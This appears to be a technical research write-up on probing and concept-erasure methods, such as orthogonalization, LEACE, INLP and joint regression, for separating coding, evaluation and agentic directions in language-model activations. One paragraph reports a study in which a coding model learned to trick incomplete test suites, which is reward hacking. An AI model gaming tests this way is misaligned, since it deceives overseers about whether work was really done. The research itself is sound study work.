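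Mathematics is a convenient control, but it is closely related to programming. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) measures how much the kinds of reasoning steps that models use differ between subjects, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on either mathematics or code improved results on the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trained models to pick the best of several answers, training on mathematics helped with code, but the reverse helped little. However, *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that training on mathematics made coding worse.

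Subtracting a mathematics-trained model may therefore remove part of the effect of training on code, and how much it removes probably depends on the model and the data. Instruction following shares less with programming, so subtracting a model trained on it would remove less of that effect but leave more general reasoning in the result. A change that appears against both controls is better evidence for a coding effect than one that appears against only one. The cleanest control would be a new run on something like the invoice records, with the same tools, answer wrapper and all-or-nothing reward as the coding run.

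Comparing models also requires a common set of axes. Du and colleagues fitted one set of feature directions to activations from all their checkpoints and kept it fixed, so that a change in a feature's value could not come from a change in its definition. The angle between the old and new coding directions is also informative, but only when there is a reference to compare it with. Heidari and colleagues' evaluation direction hardly changed over the later stages of Olmo 3's training. By that standard, a coding direction whose cosine with its earlier version fell to 0.9 over a comparable stage would have moved a lot. Computing two coding directions from different halves of the tasks in one model would show how much of such a drop is sampling error.

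Training a model on coding tasks makes them easier for it, so pairs that matched in difficulty before training may not match afterwards. Comparing only tasks that all three models almost always solve avoids this problem. Two training runs on the same subject can also differ by chance. One code run and one mathematics run are not enough to distinguish chance differences from an effect of the subject, but repeating each run with new random seeds would show how large the chance differences are.

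## What does orthogonalization remove, and what can it destroy?

Orthogonalization subtracts from a coding contrast its component along each unwanted direction, such as a published evaluation or tool-use direction. Unlike crossed prompts, it requires no new data if a researcher already has the contrast and these directions. The calculation is short, but if an unwanted direction is slightly wrong, the subtraction can also remove the coding component.

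### The projection formula

To remove a direction u from a vector d, compute

d′ = d − [(d·u) / (u·u)] u.

The fraction is the number of copies of u that d contains, and subtracting them leaves a vector perpendicular to u.

In the first section's invented example, the contrast was (1, 2, 2), with coding first, then evaluation, then agency. With clean directions, two subtractions recover the coding axis:

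- removing evaluation: (1, 2, 2) − 2 · (0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 2)
- removing agency: (1, 0, 2) − 2 · (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0)

Now suppose that the researcher built the evaluation direction by comparing graded programming problems with ungraded conversation. That difference is (1, 2, 0), which points the same way as (0.5, 1, 0). Removing it gives:

- d·u = 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2.5
- u·u = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
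- d′ = (1, 2, 2) − 2 · (0.5, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 2)

The contrast contained a coding component, but orthogonalization has removed it. Once the researcher also removes agency, nothing remains, and they could easily conclude, wrongly, that the contrast never contained coding.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The contaminated direction has a cosine of 0.89 with the clean one. Every kind of graded prompt in the example also scores higher along it than every kind of ungraded prompt, so its AUROC is 1.0.

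Milder imbalances also do damage. If coding tasks make up a share g₁ of the graded prompts and g₀ of the ungraded ones, the difference in means is e + (g₁ − g₀)c, where e and c are the evaluation and coding effects. The table shows how much remains of the contrast's coding component, originally 1, and its evaluation component, originally 2.

| Coding share, graded and ungraded | Estimated evaluation direction | Coding left | Evaluation left |
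|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% and 40% | (0.1, 1, 0) | 0.79 | −0.08 |
| 75% and 25% | (0.25, 1, 0) | 0.47 | −0.12 |
| 100% and 0% | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% and 75% | (−0.25, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.35 |

In the last row, coding is more common among the ungraded prompts, and the procedure exaggerates this imbalance. This could happen with an evaluation direction whose deployment half describes a code editor, like some of Noël's.

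Even with clean directions, orthogonalization removes part of the coding effect if the effects really overlap, because it treats whatever coding shares with evaluation as evaluation. If each pair of effects has a cosine of 0.5, removing the evaluation and agentic vectors leaves only two thirds of the coding vector's squared length. The balanced coding contrast from the previous section would keep all of it.

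### Removing two directions

When two unwanted directions are not perpendicular, the result of removing them one after the other depends on the order. Suppose the evaluation direction is clean but the agentic one is (0, 0.6, 0.8), because the prompts with tools also looked more like tests.

| Order | After one removal | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, then agency | (1, 0, 2) | (1, −0.96, 0.72) |
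| Agency, then evaluation | (1, 0.32, −0.24) | (1, 0, −0.24) |

In the top row, subtracting the agentic direction brings back an evaluation component that the researcher had just removed. Neither final vector is perpendicular to both directions.

The solution is to remove the whole plane that the two directions span. The researcher can first make the agentic direction perpendicular to the evaluation direction, which turns (0, 0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0, 0.8), and then subtract the contrast's components along both. This leaves (1, 0, 0), and starting from the agentic direction gives the same answer. For any number of independent directions, placed as the columns of a matrix U, the formula is

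d′ = d − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀd.

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of projection to isolate the effect of each of several factors, and includes a placebo factor among the vectors it projects out.

Removing the span of the directions fixes the order problem but not contamination. The directions (0.5, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span a plane that contains the entire contrast, so removing that plane would leave none of the contrast.

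Adding more directions can also bring coding into the span. For example, two of Noël's 36 evaluation directions share an evaluation framing, but one has a private chat as its deployment half and the other has a code editor. Before rescaling, their difference is the code-editor activation minus the private-chat activation, which is a coding contrast. Removing the span of all 36 directions would also remove that contrast.

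### Why a right angle proves little

The subtraction makes d′ perpendicular to u, whatever the two vectors represent. A cosine of zero between a "cleaned" coding direction and the evaluation direction is therefore not evidence that the model represents coding and evaluation independently.

Perpendicular vectors can also have overlapping effects on behaviour. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) examined steering vectors that induced both a targeted behaviour and an untargeted one, and removed their component along the untargeted behaviour's direction at every layer. The vectors still produced the targeted behaviour, but they could still induce the untargeted one.

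The angle itself depends on a choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary dot product is one such rule. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training does not single it out. At the end of a language model's computation, the score of each possible next word is the dot product of a context vector λ and a word vector γ. If we replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, then

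(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·γ,

so every prediction stays the same. The angles between word vectors do change. A matrix that leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns a right angle into 45 degrees. Training depends only on the predictions, so it cannot determine which angle is correct.

Park and colleagues proposed choosing an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under an assumption about randomly chosen words, one such inner product is uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. They had no principle for choosing it over others that meet the requirement. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this inner product made most pairs among 27 concepts nearly perpendicular, while related concepts formed visible groups.

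*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a follow-up critique of this work, found that the same transformation makes joy and sadness look perpendicular, along with categories made up of unrelated words such as "toaster" and "penguin". Random, untrained word vectors gave similar results. In a space with so many dimensions, we should expect vectors to be nearly perpendicular by default.

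The proposed inner product makes freely varying concepts perpendicular by definition, so it can't be used to test whether coding and evaluation are separate. Park and colleagues also did not study the intermediate layers, where researchers often look for concept directions. The question is still open, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

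### Erasing a concept from the activations

So far, the projection has changed a single vector, the coding contrast. Concept erasure changes every activation so that a probe can no longer detect a given property. A researcher could erase evaluation this way and then test whether a new probe can still detect coding.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Applied to evaluation, it works as follows:

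1. Train a linear classifier to distinguish graded from ungraded prompts.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the classifier's weight vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations and repeat until it does no better than guessing the most common label.

Each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones, because the altered activations have no component left along the earlier vectors. The projections can therefore be applied in any order, and together they equal a single projection. On a set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender bias from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same altered vectors still reached 85.0%.

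INLP may need many rounds, and each round removes at least one dimension. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it to five language models to remove a signal for whether a statement was correct, and AUROCs were still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) showed how to do this in one step. It proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. For a yes-or-no label, such as graded or ungraded, removing the difference in means is therefore enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP, while disturbing other relationships between words less.

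LEACE also keeps the change to the activations as small as possible. It whitens the activations (transforms them so that they vary equally in every direction), removes the subspace that predicts the label, and reverses the whitening:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the directions that vary with the label after whitening. With a yes-or-no label this simplifies to

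r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the earlier projection formula with a different inner product, applied to each activation's deviation from the average. Because the average itself stays in place, LEACE avoids a problem from the tool-call experiments, where setting a component to zero made models call tools more often.

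Belrose and colleagues used LEACE and INLP to remove information about 18 parts of speech from one layer of BERT, an older language model. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

LEACE's guarantee covers linear classifiers on the data used to fit it. An evaluation probe that scores 0.5 on those data after erasure is thus a consequence of the algebra and not a finding. The guarantee doesn't extend to:

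- **New kinds of input.** *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) fitted LEACE to remove language identity using 12 languages. A classifier's accuracy dropped clearly for those 12 but stayed near 100% for six others.
- **Individual tokens.** *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) notes that an eraser fitted to activations averaged over an input guarantees nothing about the separate tokens.
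- **Nonlinear classifiers.** Two groups can have the same average and still differ in spread or shape.

### When coding and grading occur together

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe for one property can rely on a correlated property even when the first property's features are enough to classify the examples. Their proof concerns maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

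In an invented example, each prompt has a coding coordinate and an evaluation coordinate, and the evaluation coordinate alone perfectly separates graded from ungraded prompts.

| Prompt | Coding, evaluation | Score from evaluation only | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded coding problem | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Ungraded chat | −1, −1 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| Quiz with long exam instructions | −1, 3 | 3.00 | 1.41 |
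| Colleague's request for a program | 1, −3 | −3.00 | −1.41 |

Both probes classify every prompt correctly. The nearest prompts are 1.41 from the boundary of the probe with equal weights, (0.71, 0.71), and 1 from the other's, so maximum-margin training selects the equal-weight probe. Using coding widens the margin because coding and grading happen to agree on the prompts that were hardest to classify. Projecting this probe's direction out of the activations turns the coding vector (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which halves its coding component and gives it an evaluation component.

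Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on text classifiers that did not use the unwanted property, so a correct removal would leave their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted property was the presence of negation words. INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tested between negation words and the labels, except zero. On two sets of tweets, where the unwanted properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the property was correlated with the labels.

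Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic data set where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, INLP was stopped when accuracy began to drop. Changing the unwanted property in the text then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal, so INLP had made the classifier depend more on the property it was supposed to remove.

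These results undermine the common inference that a coding probe relied on evaluation information if it gets worse after INLP removes that information. INLP may instead have damaged the coding information, and we can't tell which happened from the drop alone.

LEACE doesn't train a probe, so the margin argument doesn't apply to it, but correlated labels still contaminate its difference in means. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that if graded prompts involve coding more often than ungraded ones, LEACE must either destroy the linear coding signal or leave a difference between the average activations of graded and ungraded prompts within coding tasks, other tasks or both. If it did neither, the average graded prompt would still lie further along the coding direction, and a linear probe could use that to predict grading, which LEACE prevents on the data it is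 fitted to.

Using chest X-rays, He and colleagues measured how much removing an unwanted property reduces performance on a task. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted property was the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear probe's AUROC for the disease from 0.907 to 0.731. The best classifier they trained could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

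The paper also tests a variant that compares images with and without a tube within each diagnosis and removes only those differences. The disease probe then scored 0.865, and the tube was about as detectable as before, at 0.767. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, the variant helped only when the correlation was strong. These are image models, but the algebra applies to any activations. For coding, one would compute the difference between evaluation and non-evaluation activations separately within coding tasks and within non-coding tasks, then remove the span of the two differences.

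A projection can also be designed to preserve the target explicitly. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) designed one that removes one label's direction while leaving the activations' covariance with a second label unchanged, provided the two directions differ. They also proved that any two projections that remove the same subspace lead to identical predictions once a linear probe has been retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights). Their method can therefore help when the rest of the model stays frozen, but it can't make up for a badly chosen evaluation direction when the coding probe is retrained this way.

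### Erasure in recent language models

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested erasure on the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. It removed information about sycophancy, gender and safety, then trained a new nonlinear probe to look for what was left. After erasure with LEACE, the probe's accuracy was still, on average, 18 to 19 percentage points above that of guessing the most common label. After INLP, it was about 14 points above.

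Their own method repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and changes the activations to defeat it. It allows changes only along directions in which similar natural activations already vary, which is meant to protect other information. When they limited the loss of accuracy on a second concept to three points, the best version stayed within the limit in 37 of 39 model-concept combinations and reduced the nonlinear probe's accuracy to chance on average.

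Correlated concepts were again the hardest. The method removed gender while lowering profession accuracy by at most one point in 3 of 13 models, and by at most five points in 12. Linear methods were already enough for sycophancy.

A researcher who only wants a linear coding direction may not need nonlinear erasure. The stronger claim that the activations no longer contain evaluation information does require it, because the later layers of a language model are nonlinear.

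*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) addresses contamination when building the steering direction. Its method searches for a small subspace in which the target concept varies a lot and other concepts vary little. It outperformed other closed-form methods on four benchmarks and three open-weight models. In another test, the experimenters deliberately added confounds by oversampling certain examples. A study of coding could adapt this test by deliberately making coding more common among graded prompts and checking how much the cleaned direction changes.

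### A safer procedure

Researchers can guard against most of these failures by estimating the unwanted directions on balanced data, such as the crossed prompts, and checking the result on data not used for the removal.

1. **Split the data.** Use separate tasks and framings to estimate the unwanted directions, to train the coding probe and to test it.
2. **Estimate each direction within one kind of task at a time.** Compute the graded-minus-ungraded difference once for coding tasks and once for non-coding tasks, with tools equally common on both sides. Do the same for tools, with grading balanced.
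3. **Remove the whole span in one step.** Report how many dimensions it has, which inner product the projection uses, and what share of the coding contrast's squared length it contains.
4. **Retrain the probes.** Train a new coding probe on the altered activations and test it separately on held-out prompts for each combination of grading and tools. Train new evaluation and agentic probes too, and test them separately within coding and non-coding tasks.
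5. **Compare with random removals.** Remove many random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and retrain the coding probe each time.

The comparison in the last step shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of equal size left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser aimed at the same information raised the loss to 3.24, so how important a concept appears also depends on the method. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that even random removals worsened emotion recognition in two speech models, so a drop on that task is weak evidence about the information removed.

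Erasing an equal number of random dimensions may still be too lenient a control, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually carries very little of the activations' variation, while an evaluation direction may carry a lot. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore matches its random erasures to the real ones by energy. Another control is to fit the same eraser to shuffled labels, as the astronomy study did.

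Retraining the probes would have exposed the error in the example at the start of this section. Removing (0.5, 1, 0) eliminated coding from the confounded contrast but not from the activations. The coding vector (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, −0.4, 0), which a new probe trained on balanced prompts can still detect. The evaluation vector (0, 2, 0) becomes (−0.8, 0.4, 0), so a new evaluation probe also succeeds within each kind of task. Because the procedure was meant to remove evaluation, this second result shows that the direction was contaminated.

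## What does fitting all the labels at once add?

Orthogonalization uses evaluation and agentic directions estimated beforehand, so errors in them carry over to the result. A joint fit estimates the coding, evaluation and agentic effects together from one set of labelled activations. On the eight balanced cells, it gives the same main effects as the averages described earlier. Unlike those averages, it also works when the cells have unequal sizes, as in logs of real use, and it can control for other variables, such as prompt length.

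### Predicting activations from labels

One form of joint probing, an encoding model, applies the equation from the first section to every prompt i:

h_i = b + C_i c + E_i e + A_i a + noise.

Least squares chooses the vectors b, c, e and a that bring the predicted activations as close as possible to the real ones. If each row of a matrix Y holds a 1 and one prompt's three labels, and the same row of H holds its activation, the estimates are the rows of

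B = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀH.

The estimate of c measures how the average activation changes when the task becomes a coding task and scoring and tools stay the same.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 prompts vary only in coding and scoring, and that the true effects are c = (1, 0) and e = (0, 2).

| | Scored | Unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 400 | 100 |
| Not coding | 100 | 400 |

Of the coding prompts, 80% are scored, compared with 20% of the others. The difference in means for coding therefore includes 0.6 of the evaluation effect, and vice versa:

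- d_C = c + 0.6e = (1, 1.2)
- d_E = e + 0.6c = (0.6, 2)

Solving these two equations for c gives

c = (d_C − 0.6 d_E) / (1 − 0.6²) = (0.64, 0) / 0.64 = (1, 0).

Projecting d_E out of d_C would have given (0.59, −0.18) instead. Projection subtracts an amount of d_E that depends on the angle between the two vectors, while the regression's correction depends on how often the two labels occur together. The regression therefore keeps any real overlap between the coding and evaluation effects.

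Fitting all the labels at once could help in studies of reinforcement learning on code. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete test suite that the model could trick. They then showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other models rated the answers from 0 to 5, which gave three labels per solution. The label for predicting the tests' verdict is close to an evaluation label within coding.

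Beigi and colleagues computed a separate difference in means for each label, comparing examples rated at least 4 with examples rated at most 1. The resulting vectors predicted high ratings on held-out examples with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, but each probably contains part of the others because the labels are correlated. The labels for predicting the tests and for finding an exploit had a rank correlation of 0.58, which fell to 0.39 after the analysis accounted for solution length, training stage and several other variables. When ratings of 4 or more counted as "yes", the correlation between these two labels was 0.49, so if they were about equally common, each difference in means would include roughly half of the other label's effect. A joint regression on the same activations could separate the effects without new data.

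### Predicting labels from activations

The other form, a decoding model, runs in the opposite direction:

ŷ_i = Wᵀh_i + w₀.

Here ŷ_i contains a predicted score for each of the three labels, and W has one column of weights per label. With this model, we can measure how well the activation alone predicts which contexts are present.

Fitting ordinary linear or logistic probes for all three labels at once gives the same probes as fitting them separately, because each label has its own weights and its own error. The coding probe will still rely partly on evaluation if the two labels usually agree in the training data. To prevent this, a researcher can balance the combinations of labels or give more weight to prompts with rare combinations.

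Predicting all the labels allows a stricter test, in which a prompt counts as correct only if every label is right. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three properties of user requests: whether they need outside information, whether they need further processing such as arithmetic, and whether they change something in the world, as a booking does. The 1,600 training requests included 200 for each of the eight combinations of these properties. Half of the requests came from scenarios that each supplied one request per combination, which weakens any link between a request's subject and its labels.

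On 920 test requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right 97.3%, 97.3% and 99.2% of the time, and all three were right on 94.0% of requests. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 93.9%, so a probe was hardly more likely to misclassify a request that another had misclassified. Across four models, all three probes were right on 92.5% to 94.8% of requests.

Some of this success may come from the wording of the requests. Choo and colleagues labelled a request as changing the world based on its explicit verbs, so "find a hotel" did not count even if the user meant to book one. To test for reliance on wording, they wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One quotes a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the report's text in the request already includes the requested number. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to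 24 percentage points on these requests.

This is the closest published design to a joint probe for coding, evaluation and agency, although it has no label for coding or evaluation. Its closest label to an agentic context is the property of changing the world. Choo and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each label (layers 14, 7 and 16 in Llama). That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but comparing the three directions would require a common layer.

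### Weights are not patterns

A probe's weight vector often differs from the concept's activation pattern, which is the change that the concept makes in the activations. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this term and explain the difference for brain recordings, where each sensor corresponds to one number in h.

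In one of their examples, two groups have average readings of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first sensor carries information about the group. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2) because the two sensors share noise, and it uses the second sensor to cancel noise in the first. This raises the correlation between its output and the true group from 0.83 to 0.92. Someone who assumed that larger weights meant more signal would wrongly conclude that the second sensor carried more information about the group.

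To recover the patterns, Haufe and colleagues proved that one should compute

A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹,

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the activations and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the probes' outputs. (This A is a matrix of patterns, one per column, and not the agentic label.) For a single probe, the pattern is proportional to Σ_x w. In the example, Σ_x has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), so

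Σ_x w = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0),

which correctly assigns the whole signal to the first sensor. The weights and the pattern have a cosine of only 0.45.

The gap is at least as large in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares weights, patterns and differences in means for 150 probes. The median cosine between pattern and difference in means was 0.99, while the median between weights and pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also varied with the training questions, whereas the difference in means was stable for each task and layer.

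The pattern closely matches the difference in means because, for a yes-or-no label, the covariance between the activations and the label is proportional to that difference. Converting a coding probe's weights into a pattern therefore doesn't remove a confound, since the result is still the same mixture of coding, evaluation and agency. Applying the formula to all three probes at once helps, because Σ_ŝ⁻¹ corrects for correlations between their outputs. If the probes predict the labels almost perfectly, the result is nearly the same as the effects from the encoding model.

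The cosine between two probes' weights can even have the opposite sign to the cosine between the effects they detect. Suppose that the coding effect is (1, 0) and the evaluation effect is (0.5, 0.87), so their cosine is 0.5. A coding probe unaffected by evaluation must have weights perpendicular to the evaluation effect, such as (0.87, −0.5). An evaluation probe unaffected by coding must have weights such as (0, 1). The cosine between these weight vectors is −0.5, which wrongly suggests that the two effects point in opposing directions.

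Researchers should therefore compare patterns with patterns, and use weights only for classification. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this, using the difference in means as the concept's direction and a version corrected for covariance only to measure accuracy. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also recommends patterns, because classifier weights predict a concept well but give its direction inaccurately. The same problem may affect Cheng and colleagues' finding that the probes for needing a tool and calling one are nearly perpendicular. If they compared weights, the angle doesn't measure how much the two patterns overlap.

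### When the labels almost always agree

If coding, scoring and tools always occur together, their label columns in Y are identical and YᵀY has no inverse, so a regression cannot divide the total between them any better than the simple contrast could. Software may still return an answer. Ridge regression, which penalizes large effects, splits the total equally. Given the contrast (1, 2, 2), it would report about (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) for each of coding, evaluation and agency, so three identical vectors are a warning sign that the labels may not have varied separately.

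Labels that merely tend to agree make the estimates less precise. For two labels with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.9 the variance grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²) = 1 / 0.19 = 5.3, and the standard error by √5.3 = 2.3. The same 1 − ρ² was the denominator in the two-label example. As the labels agree more often, the regression subtracts two nearly equal vectors and divides by a small number, which magnifies the noise. With three labels, each pair correlated at 0.9, the variance grows 6.8-fold.

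The information comes from the mismatched prompts, such as unscored coding and scored non-coding. If each label is present in half of N prompts and a share q of the prompts is mismatched, then ρ = 1 − 2q. The variance of the estimated coding effect along any axis is

σ² / [N q (1 − q)],

where σ² is the variance of the noise along that axis. When q is small, this is close to σ² divided by the number of mismatched prompts.

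| Mismatched prompts out of 2,000 | Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | no estimate | no estimate |

If 100 of the 2,000 prompts are mismatched, the full set gives an estimate only as precise as 380 balanced prompts would. Adding another 100 mismatched prompts, split evenly between the two kinds, cuts the variance by 47%. Adding 100 ordinary prompts instead cuts it by less than 1%. A researcher who already has many coding episodes and chats should therefore collect more mismatched prompts.

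The data should include both unscored coding tasks and scored non-coding tasks. If unscored coding is missing, the regression still gives a coding effect, but only from comparing scored prompts with each other. Applying that effect to unscored coding assumes that the effects of coding and scoring add, which can't be tested with these data.

Correlated labels also distort the cosine between the estimated effects. The data determine the sum of the coding and evaluation effects much better than their difference, so when noise makes one estimate too large along some axis, it tends to make the other too small there. Suppose the true effects are perpendicular and have length 5, in a space of 2,048 dimensions with noise of standard deviation 1 along each. With 2,000 prompts and a label correlation of 0.9, the estimated effects would have a cosine of about −0.4, which a researcher could mistake for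 evidence that coding and evaluation oppose each other. Estimating the two effects from separate halves of the data prevents this bias, although the estimates remain noisy.

### What do activations add to what we already know?

A coding probe can succeed by detecting scoring or tools, or by picking up words that occur in programming tasks. Conditional probing measures what the activations contribute beyond such information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the known information B together with the activations h, and another on B alone. The result is the difference in performance:

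Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The zeros only stand in for the missing activations. The more common method tests h and B separately and subtracts B's score from h's, which can give the wrong answer when the two contain different information. Suppose that h identifies a word's part of speech only in the ambiguous cases, and B identifies it in all the others. Because ambiguous words are rare, h would score lower than B and the difference would be negative. Conditional probing would instead measure the improvement from adding h to B, which comes from the ambiguous cases.

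The choice of method changed a result about ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word vectors. Measured by simple subtraction, part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 bits in the first of these layers to 0.16 in the second. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the word vectors, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already contained.

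Subtracting a text-only classifier's score from an activation probe's score can also exaggerate what activations contribute. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports this difference. For the two larger Gemma 3 models, the text classifier's AUROC was below the chance level of 0.5, which widened the gap.

For a coding study, B could contain the scoring and tool labels. Suppose that half the prompts involve coding, coding and scoring correlate at 0.9, and tools vary independently. If the activations encoded only scoring, an ordinary coding probe would get 0.71 of the one available bit from them, but conditional probing would get zero. If the activations encoded coding perfectly, they would add at most 0.29 bits, because the scoring label already supplies the rest. On crossed prompts, those same activations could add the full bit.

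B could also include word counts, but a result of zero would be hard to interpret. Noël's word-based classifier separated test from deployment prompts almost perfectly, and it did equally well at separating harmful from harmless requests. Words probably identify ordinary coding prompts just as easily, so activations would add almost nothing even if the model represents coding clearly. Including word counts is informative only if the data contain prompts whose words are misleading, such as the page of code from a box of old letters.

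### Training in some contexts and testing in others

A coding probe trained on all eight cells can succeed without finding anything that coding prompts share. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a small neural network that read the handwritten digits 1 to 8 and reported whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A linear probe on the network's last hidden layer could learn almost any of the 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two groups of four, including the meaningless ones. This is possible because a space with many dimensions leaves room to separate the groups.

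Their solution is to train a probe on some conditions and test it on others, a method called cross-condition generalization. Only the two divisions that the network had learned to report passed this test. Bernardi and colleagues also recorded neurons in monkeys that had to work out which of two sets of rules applied. In one prefrontal area, shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary probe identified which set applied about 90% of the time, but a probe tested on conditions it hadn't been trained on performed at chance.

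*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapted the task to Llama and Qwen models, using made-up words and rules that reversed without warning. After the models were fine-tuned on sequences from the task, an ordinary probe identified the current rules with 86.9% accuracy. Accuracy across conditions was only 66.6%, where guessing would give 50%, so much of what the ordinary probe used was evidently specific to particular conditions.

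A researcher can train the coding probe on one combination of scoring and tools and test it on the others. Each test compares coding prompts with non-coding prompts that have the same scoring and tools, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting scoring or tools. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test prompts | AUROC of a probe trained on scored tasks with tools | AUROC of a new probe trained on the same kind of prompt |
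|---|---|---|
| Scored, with tools | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Scored, without tools | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Unscored, with tools | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Unscored chat | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The transferred probe works well on scored agentic tasks but is at chance on unscored chat. The new probe shows that the model still distinguishes coding from other tasks in chat, but along a different direction. The original direction is therefore not a general coding direction. It might reflect something that occurs only in scored agentic coding, such as preparing to edit a program and run its tests. If the new probe had also scored 0.50 in chat, there would be no linear sign of coding in chat at that layer.

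A probe that mixes coding, evaluation and agency would give a different result. The probe (1, 2, 2) from the first section still has a coding component, so it ranks coding prompts above non-coding prompts in every row, but only weakly. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, its AUROC would be 0.68 in all four rows, compared with 0.92 for a clean coding probe. At its original threshold, however, it would classify almost every unscored chat as non-coding, so its accuracy there would be about 50%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could mistake a shift in the scores for a missing coding direction, and should therefore report AUROC as well.

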